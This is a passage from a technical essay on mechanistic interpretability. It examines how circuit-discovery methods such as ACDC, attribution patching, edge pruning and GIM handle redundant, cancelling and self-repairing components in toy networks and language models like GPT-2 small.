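A second set of simulations used coefficients between −0.1 and 0.1, which Mazaheri and colleagues describe as a stress test for cancelling paths. PC and IGSP got 15 to 19 edges wrong at every value of δ, while the new algorithm got about 6 wrong at δ = 5 and 4 or 5 at δ = 10. This gap is weaker evidence that the algorithm copes with cancellation than it appears, because if no coefficient exceeds 0.1, a two-edge path has a strength of at most 0.01 and can rarely offset a direct edge. PC and IGSP probably failed mainly because most edges were too weak for their tests to detect. For k of 2 or more, the new algorithm could also choose extra interventions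 during the run, while PC and IGSP used a fixed dataset.

The theorem is therefore better evidence than the simulations are that joint interventions can handle cancellation. It also carries over to neural networks more easily, because rerunning the same prompt with and without an ablation introduces no sampling noise. However, the network may not meet the theorem's condition.

### Testing the two toy networks

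Mazaheri and colleagues don't discuss networks like DUPLICATE and COMPENSATING, but their definition is easy to apply to such networks. Let x be 1 throughout, so that the remaining variables are A1, A2 and y.

| Network and edge | Held fixed | Intervention | Result | Does the edge pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPLICATE, A1 → y | Nothing | A1 set to 0 | y stays at 1 | No |
| DUPLICATE, A2 → y | Nothing | A2 set to 0 | y stays at 1 | No |
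| COMPENSATING, A1 → A2 | Nothing | A1 set to 0 | A2 rises from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| COMPENSATING, A1 → y | A2 at 0 | A1 set to 0 | y falls from 1 to 0 | Yes |
| COMPENSATING, A2 → y | Nothing | A2 set to 0 | y stays at 1 | No |
| COMPENSATING, A2 → y | Nothing | A2 set to 1 | y rises from 1 to 2 | Yes |

DUPLICATE violates even the weaker condition. A1 has only one route to y, so y is its most immediate child and nothing can cancel the effect, yet ablating A1 doesn't change y. A larger budget doesn't help, because step 1 of the algorithm draws no edges when no single ablation produces a response, which leaves step 3 with no candidates for its joint interventions.

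In COMPENSATING, both of A1's edges pass. Ablating A1 alone leaves y unchanged, which violates intervention faithfulness, but when A2 can't respond, the same ablation lowers y from 1 to 0. The weaker condition fails only at A2. Zero ablation and patching from the other input both replace A2's output of 0 with 0, so neither changes anything. A researcher would have to find a nonzero value elsewhere, for example in a run with A1 ablated, where A2 outputs 1. Inserting that value into the intact network raises y to 2 and reveals the edge.

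The value chosen for the dormant component A2 also determines whether the algorithm finds that A1 produces the output y. If the intervention sets A2 to 1, the algorithm recovers all three edges with k = 2. If it sets A2 to 0, the algorithm finds only A1 → A2. Because it has no evidence that A2 affects y, step 2 has no chain from A1 to y and never proposes the edge A1 → y, although that edge would have passed its test.

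Saturation and cancellation are therefore different failures. In DUPLICATE, y is at its ceiling, so switching A1 off doesn't change it. In COMPENSATING, A1 has its full effect on y through the direct edge, but an equal and opposite effect arrives through A2. Holding A2 at its normal value reveals A1's role in COMPENSATING but not in DUPLICATE, where that value keeps y at its ceiling. To see A1's role in DUPLICATE, the researcher has to switch A2 off as well, or start from x = 0 and switch A1 on. This problem doesn't appear in the linear analysis because linear functions never saturate, but transformers contain functions that do, including the softmax inside each attention head.

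### Where the comparison is imperfect

A change set covers every variable in the system, but circuit discovery usually measures only the final output and so misses useful evidence. In COMPENSATING, ablating A1 leaves y the same but changes A2 from 0 to 1, so a researcher who recorded A2 would see that it had taken over. Recording more variables would not help in DUPLICATE, where ablating A1 changes no other variable.

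Gene researchers want to know which edges exist, whereas circuit researchers want to know which edges matter for a task. In a transformer, almost every component has an edge to almost every later one, so an algorithm that recovered the exact graph would return roughly the whole network. Circuit discovery needs a narrower assumption than intervention faithfulness, one that covers only the components involved in one behaviour, on the prompts tested, under the chosen ablation and threshold. Taken literally, intervention faithfulness would require nearly every component of GPT-2 small to affect the output on every task, which is implausible.

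Each of those qualifications can change the answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what causal evidence in interpretability can support, conclude that circuit discovery establishes the effect of one particular ablation on the prompts tested, but does not yet show that the behaviour has a unique location. The choice of prompts matters too. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model whose output depends on only one of two inputs, which are always equal in the test data. A simplified causal model that attributes the output to the wrong input still counts as a valid abstraction. It makes wrong predictions only when the inputs differ.

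Finally, the methods treat null results differently. When an intervention on i has no visible effect on j, Mazaheri and colleagues' algorithm still keeps an edge between them if a chain of other responses connects the two. It deletes the edge only if j still doesn't respond when every other route is blocked. With k = 1 it can't block any routes, so it keeps too many edges. Circuit discovery usually makes the opposite mistake and discards a component after a single null result. Keeping too many is safer for an auditor who wants to clear components of involvement in some harmful behaviour.

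### Overdetermination and preemption

Circuit researchers who assume that every involved component changes the output when ablated need a definition of "involved" that doesn't depend on the ablation. Philosophers have long faced this problem, and Halpern and Pearl's formulation in *Causes and Explanations* (2005) fits neural networks well. They take all the equations and relevant facts as given and ask which events actually caused the outcome. Even with complete knowledge of the system, this question is hard to answer.

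David Lewis proposed a counterfactual theory of causation in *Causation* (1973). As Baltimore (2011) summarises it, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second, and one event causes another if a chain of such dependences links them. A single ablation tests for this kind of dependence. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers have taken the counterfactual theory for granted and inherited its known problems, which bias their results in predictable ways.

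One of these problems is overdetermination, where several causes all operate and each is sufficient for the effect. In Halpern and Pearl's example, two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest. Either match alone would have burned it down, so the fire doesn't depend on either one. DUPLICATE has the same structure. Mueller describes how this could happen with two neurons that both activate a third. Either neuron alone would push the third close to its maximum, so removing one when both are active makes little difference.

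In preemption, by contrast, only one of the potential causes operates. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so if hers had missed. COMPENSATING has this structure when x is 1. A1 corresponds to Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, and A2 corresponds to Billy's rock hitting it, which happens only if hers doesn't.

Halpern and Pearl handle both cases by testing for dependence under changed circumstances, which they call a contingency. If the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the first arsonist's match, so that match is a cause. The second match is a cause for the same reason. If Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw is also a cause.

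This seems to make Billy's throw a cause as well, since the bottle would have depended on him if Suzy had not thrown. Halpern and Pearl exclude this by requiring that a contingency not interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we keep that fact fixed and imagine Suzy not throwing, the bottle survives, so the contingency isn't allowed. To draw this distinction, the model needs a variable for whether each rock hit. If it includes only the throws and the state of the bottle, we can't tell Suzy's role from Billy's, just as a researcher who looks only at y can't tell DUPLICATE from COMPENSATING.

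Joseph Halpern later modified the definition so that a test may hold other variables only at their actual values. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses this version and calls the held variables witnesses. The modified definition distinguishes cancellation from saturation in the toy networks. Holding A2 at its actual value of 0 shows that A1 is a cause in COMPENSATING. In DUPLICATE, setting A1 to 0 while holding A2 at its actual value of 1 leaves y unchanged, so only the two copies together count as a cause.

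In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) applied witnesses to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They noised the name movers and the backup name movers as separate groups, with everything else free to respond. The backups had an effect of 0.74 on the logit difference and the name movers only 0.14, so the usual measure ranked the backups above the components they back up. They then repeated the comparison while holding different sets of downstream components at their normal values, and averaged over those sets. The name movers now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

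These figures also complicate Mueller's account of preemption, in which single ablations would find the primary component and miss the backup. This holds only if the backup makes up for a small part of the loss. In COMPENSATING, the backup makes up for the whole loss, so ablating the primary component has no measured effect. In GPT-2 small, the name movers' measured effect was small and the backups were already substantially active.

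Witnesses don't always help, though. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues built them into a search algorithm, holding every eligible downstream component fixed worsened all three circuit scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made circuits more specific to their task but worsened the other two scores, possibly because the algorithm already patches components in groups, which exposes some of the same interactions.

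Lewis's chains of dependence raise another problem, because dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, in COMPENSATING, ablating A1 changes A2, and changing A2 can change y, yet ablating A1 doesn't change y. Intervention faithfulness assumes this can't happen, since it requires an intervention to affect everything downstream. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* notes that Lewis later proposed a fairly radical revision of his theory in response to doubts about how it handled preemption.

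A circuit search can therefore miss the early steps of a computation if it measures only effects on the output. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. Earlier researchers had found a circuit for this that included a layer 3 feature for predicting the next number, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found features for individual numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. The search also found a feature for numbers inside citations, which probably reflects the test data more than the way the model counts. But including every local dependence between features would soon make a circuit too large to understand.

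To find redundant causes, Mueller recommends ablating components when they are active and activating them when they are not. This would reveal both copies in DUPLICATE, but it would still miss A1 in COMPENSATING unless the researcher also holds A2 fixed.

There is good experimental evidence of preemption in real models, including the backup name movers. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each one makes a measurable difference on its own. But most searches discard any component whose effect falls below some threshold. If ten components each contribute a tenth of an effect, a search with a threshold of 15% will discard them all.

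## What search algorithms do with redundant paths

When a network contains two copies of a component, a search may return both, one or neither. The result depends on how the algorithm treats the rest of the network while it tests each part. Current algorithms belong to three families. Greedy methods delete edges one at a time, gradient methods estimate the effect of every deletion at once, and mask methods train a switch for each edge.

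The basic versions of all three date from 2023 and 2024, and today's tools build on them. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes gradient estimates as the usual first pass, after which researchers directly patch only a short list of components. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tasks and models for comparing circuit methods, includes refined gradient methods, learned masks and a combination of the two.

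### Deleting edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a greedy algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole graph, G, and prunes it to a subgraph, H.

1. Take the nodes in order, from the output back to the input.
2. For each edge into the current node, replace the value it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt, and run the model.
3. Compute D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H), where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
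4. If the result is below a threshold τ, delete the edge for good, so that all later tests run without it. Otherwise keep it.

In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

When ACDC is run on the toy networks, the clean input is x = 1 and the corrupted input is x = 0, so a deleted edge carries 0. The change in y can replace the KL divergence.

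| Network | Edge tested | y without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUPLICATE | A2 → y | 1 | Delete |
| DUPLICATE | A1 → y | 0 | Keep |
| DUPLICATE | x → A2 | 1 | Delete |
| DUPLICATE | x → A1 | 0 | Keep |
| COMPENSATING | A2 → y | 1 | Delete |
| COMPENSATING | A1 → y | 0 | Keep |
| COMPENSATING | x → A2, then A1 → A2 | 1 | Delete both |
| COMPENSATING | x → A1 | 0 | Keep |

ACDC returns x → A1 → y for both networks. In DUPLICATE, this result depends on the order of testing, because ACDC keeps whichever copy it tests last. Conmy and colleagues found the same thing when they built this function into a one-layer transformer. They treat the order as a setting for the user to choose, and report that it also affected one of their searches in a trained model.

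In COMPENSATING, ACDC finds A1 in either order, although ablating A1 has no effect on y. Deleting only the edge A1 → y leaves A2's input unchanged, so A2, the backup, stays off and y falls, as it would if we held A2 fixed. But ACDC deletes the edge A2 → y, because A2 outputs 0 on both inputs.

That deletion also lets ACDC find the edge from x to A1. If A2 → y were still in place, deleting x → A1 would activate A2, and y would stay at 1. A greedy search over whole components is more fragile. If it works back from the output, it drops A2 and keeps A1. But if it works forward from the input, it ablates A1 first, which leaves y unchanged, so it drops A1, has to keep A2, and returns the backup as the entire circuit.

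### Estimating every edge from a gradient

ACDC needs at least one run of the model per edge, which is impractical for large models. CodeLlama-13B, for example, has 3.88 million edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced as a circuit search, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, the step that computes gradients. It scores the edge from u to v as

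score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the clean prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and L is the score or loss of interest. The formula multiplies the change in what the edge carries by the gradient from the clean run, which treats the rest of the network as linear. Averaged over several tasks, EAP recovered known circuits better than earlier methods, including ACDC.

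In DUPLICATE the slope is zero, because A1 and A2 add up to 2 when x is 1, and min(1, A1 + A2) is flat above 1. Every edge scores 0, so EAP finds neither copy.

In COMPENSATING, if L is simply y, EAP gives A1 → y a score of −1, which is correct. But x → A1 scores 0 because A1's two routes to y cancel, and A2 → y scores 0 because A2 doesn't change between the two inputs. So the edges with nonzero scores connect A1 to the output but not to the input, and A2 to the input but not to the output. If we kept only those edges and then, as Hanna and colleagues do, removed any component left without an incoming or an outgoing edge, no circuit would remain.

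Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG to deal with zero gradients. IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for finding out which inputs matter. EAP-IG averages the slope over m points on a straight line from the corrupted input x′ to the clean input x:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v), evaluated at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m

They use m = 5. In DUPLICATE, the five points are x = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, where A1 + A2 is 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so A1 → y and A2 → y each get a score of size 0.4. With more points, the scores approach 0.5. EAP-IG therefore finds both copies and splits the credit between them, and with n copies each would get about 1/n.

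This works because changing the input changes both copies together. If we moved only A1 from 1 to 0 and left A2 at 1, the sum would go from 2 to 1 and the slope would be zero all the way. EAP-IG makes no difference to COMPENSATING, where every function is linear, so the slopes are the same everywhere.

### Better estimates of the wrong quantity

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied the same approximation for whole components instead of edges. They use it as a filter, patching the highest-ranked components to check them. This exposes components that the gradient overrates, but not those it misses. They identified two common causes of misses:

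- **Saturated attention.** A head's softmax can be so close to 0 or 1 that its slope is nearly zero. Their remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after it.
- **Cancellation.** If a component's direct and indirect effects nearly offset each other, a small error in estimating one of them can make the total look far smaller than it is.

For cancellation they use GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then averages the sizes of the estimates:

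importance(n) = 1/(L − 1) · Σ |estimate for n with layer ℓ blocked|, summed over all layers ℓ

In COMPENSATING, A1 and A2 can be treated as two layers. The ordinary estimate for A1 is −1 × (1 − 1) = 0. It is −1 with A2 blocked and 0 with A1's own layer blocked, so GradDrop gives A1 an importance of 1. It still gives A2 an importance of 0, because every version of the estimate multiplies the slope by A2's change in output, which is zero. GradDrop doesn't help with DUPLICATE either, because the slope there is zero whichever layer is blocked.

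In Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, the attention fix corrected most of the misses among attention components. GradDrop recovered a few neurons whose importance the gradient had greatly underestimated. Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts.

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate differently, by adding the curvature that a straight-line approximation ignores. If patching changes a component's activation by δ, the main part of the error is ½δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of the output score. The correction requires one more backward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that takes several small steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

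Zhang and Wang estimate the effect of patching one component while the others stay intact. In DUPLICATE that effect is exactly zero, so EAP's estimate was already accurate. The effect of patching two components together also includes a cross term for the pair, where redundancy would show up. Zhang and Wang leave out these cross terms because the terms don't affect a ranking of single components and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components.

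Kramár and colleagues also describe a check that does involve joint patching. To estimate how large an effect their method might have missed, they patch random subsets of components, including each component with probability p, and compare the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't. They note that interactions between components bias the result, but this bias is useful in the toy networks. Patching A1 lowers y only if A2 is also patched, so A1 has an estimated effect of size p, as does A2. This is true in both networks, so the check detects even the dormant backup. But it can't distinguish the two networks, and with n copies the estimate shrinks to pⁿ⁻¹.

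### Training a mask

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the search as an optimisation problem. They freeze the model's weights and attach a trainable mask z, between 0 and 1, to every edge. The input to node i becomes

Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · ỹⱼ]

where yⱼ is the output of node j in the current run and ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 leaves the edge intact, and a mask of 0 replaces its value with the corrupted one. Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty that pushes the number of edges down. The masks are random variables whose distribution favours exact zeros and ones, and the algorithm rounds them at the end.

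Edge Pruning trains its edge masks together, so the value of one edge depends on which others are switched on. On the IOI task with 200 examples, it reached a KL divergence of 0.25, compared with 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP with equally small circuits. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, ACDC took over five hours, and EAP took 21 seconds.

In DUPLICATE, masks z1 and z2 on the two edges into y give y = min(1, z1 + z2). One open edge is enough to match the full network, and opening the second only adds to the penalty. Edge Pruning therefore keeps one copy, and which one depends on the random initialization.

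COMPENSATING has two equally good solutions. The intact network uses x → A1 → y. The other solution is x → A2 → y, which works because deleting the edge A1 → A2 gives A2 an input of 0 in place of A1's output, so A2 computes 1 − 0 and passes 1 to y. Both circuits have two edges and perfect circuit faithfulness, so the training objective scores them equally, even though A2 contributes nothing in the intact network.

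Bhaskar and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity by running Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small from 12 random starts for each of three tasks. The circuits matched the full model about equally well, but most pairs shared 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in either one. Redundancy would explain this, but so would many weak edges close to the cutoff, and we can't tell which from the overlap alone. The researchers also found edges whose removal disturbed the circuit but not the full model, and they suggest that the search may have missed backups that the full model still had.

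One way to make the search keep both copies is to add a second loss, as *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) does. This loss is computed on what is left of the model after the circuit has been cut out. It is the cross-entropy between the remainder's answers and a uniform distribution, so it penalises a remainder that does better than guessing. In DUPLICATE, a circuit with only A1 leaves A2 in the remainder, which still outputs 1 and is penalised. The same happens in COMPENSATING, because cutting out A1's route activates A2. To avoid the penalty, the circuit has to include part of the backup's route as well. Unlike GradDrop or integrated gradients, this loss can reveal a dormant backup, because it tests the network with the primary component removed.

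### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues generalised the problem by classifying the edges that enter a node according to how their signals combine. An AND gate requires all of its inputs, an OR gate requires only one, and each input to an ADDER gate contributes separately. As Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out, noising inputs one at a time misses an OR gate, and denoising them one at a time misses an AND gate. Either method detects all the inputs of an ADDER gate.

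How much of a gate an algorithm recovers also depends on its family:

| Method | OR edges found by noising | AND edges found by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy removal (ACDC) | One per gate | One per gate |
| Gradient estimate (EAP) | None | None |
| Learned masks (Edge Pruning) | One per gate | One per gate |

Greedy removal finds one of the redundant edges because its earlier deletions are never undone, so the last remaining edge becomes essential. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each edge with all the others intact, so no redundant edge becomes essential.

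Chen and colleagues also worked out that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and just one edge from each OR gate. An algorithm that rewards faithfulness and small size is therefore working as designed when it drops the second copy. They measure completeness by how much damage removing the circuit does, and the smallest circuit with the best possible completeness contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate.

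Their remedy is to run both kinds of intervention and minimise the sum of the two errors:

D(full model on clean prompt ‖ circuit with noising) + D(full model on corrupted prompt ‖ circuit with denoising)

The ACDC version adds the two changes in KL divergence before comparing the total with τ. The EAP version adds the scores from the clean and corrupted runs. The Edge Pruning version trains two sets of masks and averages them, because training one set on both errors can make the gradients interfere.

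Comparing the two searches also classifies the edges. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. The comparison requires circuits of similar size, since otherwise many ADDER edges appear in only one of them. To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same node in GPT-2 small. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and clearly more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one edge did little damage.

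On the toy networks, denoising lets the combined method find both copies in DUPLICATE, but the method still misses the backup in COMPENSATING because neither noising nor denoising detects it. None of the three gates represents a component like this backup, which switches on because another is off, unless we count a negative term as part of an ADDER gate.

Chen and colleagues tested the combined method on GPT-2 small with IOI, the later-year task and a grammatical agreement task ("Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves"). They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found by the combined method did more damage to the model than removing one found by noising alone, and the difference was largest for EAP. This would be expected if noising misses some of the redundant edges.

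The combined method's circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues ran each method 30 times and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, pairs found by noising alone disagreed on more edges than pairs found by the combined method, by about 90 edges for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. These differences don't show how much variation remained. The combined version of Edge Pruning averages two sets of masks, which may by itself reduce random variation, so its figure is weaker evidence about OR gates than the ACDC figure.

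The combined method barely changed circuit faithfulness, except with EAP, where it improved faithfulness considerably. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better, and they call their contribution mainly theoretical. Their analysis predicts little change, because a second OR edge adds nothing to faithfulness once the first is in the circuit.

Their breakdown of the IOI circuit gives some idea of how redundancy is distributed. OR gates almost always received edges from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually combined heads with different roles. ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than either. This is reassuring for ordinary searches, because noising alone finds ADDER edges.

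### Gradient rankings in small trained models

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradients with ablations in small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Ye tested the models on longer lists than they had seen in training. Ye ranked each model's 20 components (16 attention heads and 4 MLP layers) by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and then by how much accuracy fell when each was ablated alone. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting. In one sorting model it was −0.18.

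Some components, which Ye calls Gradient Bloats, had large gradients but small ablation effects. Ye attributes this mismatch to redundancy. In the sorting models, ablating one of them reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, whereas ablating them together reduced it by 43.8 points. In one model, the single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, but the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero.

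The factor of 14 overstates the interaction because it compares the joint loss with the average single loss instead of the sum of the single losses. Ye classed 35 attention heads as Gradient Bloats across ten sorting models. If each joint ablation covered all of a model's Bloats, about 3.5 heads on average, the single losses would add up to around 11 points. The joint loss was about four times that, which is still strong evidence of redundancy.

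For these heads, single ablation seems to have been less reliable than gradients, although Ye presents this as a failure of gradients. The gradients ranked the heads highly, and joint ablation showed that the heads mattered. Gradients failed more clearly on the components that Ye calls Hidden Heroes, which had small gradients but large ablation effects. In the reversal models, ablating the top two reduced performance by 36.4 points on average.

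These results also differ from those for DUPLICATE, where the gradient was too small instead of too large. Ye measured gradients with respect to weights, whereas EAP multiplies a change in activation by a slope. Ye's models got many of the test lists wrong, so their outputs were probably less saturated than the toy network's. Ye's correlations therefore don't measure EAP's accuracy, and they come from models far smaller than GPT-2 small.

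### Building joint ablation into the gradient

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) addresses one source of redundancy. Suppose an attention head gives two positions a weight of 0.5 each, and both hold the same information. If we suppress one position's score, the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. The output changes only if we suppress both scores, so they form an OR gate inside a single head.

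They prove that the gradient nearly vanishes in this situation. If sⱼ is the weight on position j and gⱼ is the slope of the output with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to the underlying score aⱼ is

∂(output)/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

When all the positions with substantial weight have the same slope g, the differences between their slopes are zero and the remaining terms have tiny weights, so the gradient is close to zero. For example, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and slopes of 1, 1 and 0, the first score's gradient is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0 + 0 × 1) = 0.

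Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), runs the model as usual but raises the softmax temperature in the backward pass, which flattens the weights. If the weights in the example became 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gradient would be 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08, up to a constant factor, and the score would no longer look irrelevant. Edin and colleagues chose this adjustment by experiment because it approximated the effect of ablating several scores together.

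GIM makes two other changes. It treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant, so that the other components don't appear to grow when one shrinks. It also corrects a double count that occurs when a network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If Q = 4X and K = 5X, then reducing X from 3 to 0 changes QK by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360, so GIM halves it.

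GIM achieved the best results on the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that accounting for interactions improves circuits in practice, although the benchmark measures circuit faithfulness and doesn't directly test whether GIM recovers more redundant components. GIM's adjustments apply only to attention, normalisation and multiplication. They don't change the slope of min(1, A1 + A2), so GIM would still give both copies in DUPLICATE a score of zero.

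## Components that take over when others are ablated

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair in GPT-2 small while looking for more name mover heads. They had already found three in the IOI circuit and ablated all three at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. They then looked for the heads that had compensated for the ablation by using path patching, which changes a head's output only along paths that reach the logits without passing through another head. They picked the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers.

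Only four of the eight heads behave much like name movers in the intact model. Of the others, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the first mention of the subject, and one seems to track the subject of each clause. The cutoff at eight was a choice, and a later analysis of interaction effects conflicts with some of the labels.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference before and after they set the three name movers to zero.

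| | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11 and that of the other heads by 1.17, so the backups account for only about half of the repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that the negative name movers' effect weakens when the name movers are ablated, which probably explains some of the rest.

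Single ablations miss much of these heads' combined effect. Ablating the eleven name movers and backups one at a time lowers the logit difference by a total of 0.67, but ablating them all together lowers it by 1.30. Even with all eleven ablated, about half of the original logit difference remains.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a larger model while trying to automate ablation studies. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, and 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each attention and MLP layer, they compared two measures of importance:

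- The **direct effect** is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed.
- The **total effect** is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced by its output on another prompt and later layers can respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, so later layers must have been offsetting the loss. Otherwise, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

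McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer to find which ones compensated. After they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. Many later MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After the ablation, these layers lowered it less.

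They illustrate the difference with a toy model, y = x + f, in which x normally equals the input u. In the self-repair version, f is 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise. Setting x to 0 therefore makes f equal to u, and y doesn't change. This is how COMPENSATING responds to a zero ablation of A1. In the erasure version, f = −x, so y is 0 with or without the ablation. The total effect of x is zero in both versions, but only self-repair preserves an output.

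Across all the prompts, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. Attention layers did more of the repair after early ablations. Nearly all of the repair came from MLP layers erasing less when the ablation was at layer 23 of 32. Because McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, their results don't identify the heads responsible. The results also don't show whether layer 20 replaced only the lost logit or also the information that layer 18 would have passed to later layers.

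### Repair without a replacement

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text instead of a narrow task. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the 0.3 difference is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

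They found repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of each layer run side by side, so no head or MLP comes after these heads and could take over from them. What does come after them is LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size before the model computes the logits. If this number is S before the ablation and S′ afterwards, then

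change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies what remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′, the ratio of the LayerNorm scale before ablation to the scale after, is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the loss, although no other component has changed its output.

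On average, this rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. They also describe it as a share of the repair, which is different from a share of the direct effect. Most of the remaining repair must come from later heads and MLPs.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair in the MLPs to a mechanism they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If the head is ablated, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7x, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. The difference counts as 0.7x of self-repair, even though no component has taken over the head's function and the ablation has only removed a cancellation that was present in the intact model.

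A few neurons often do much of this repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active repairing neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But which neurons do the repair varies with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens.

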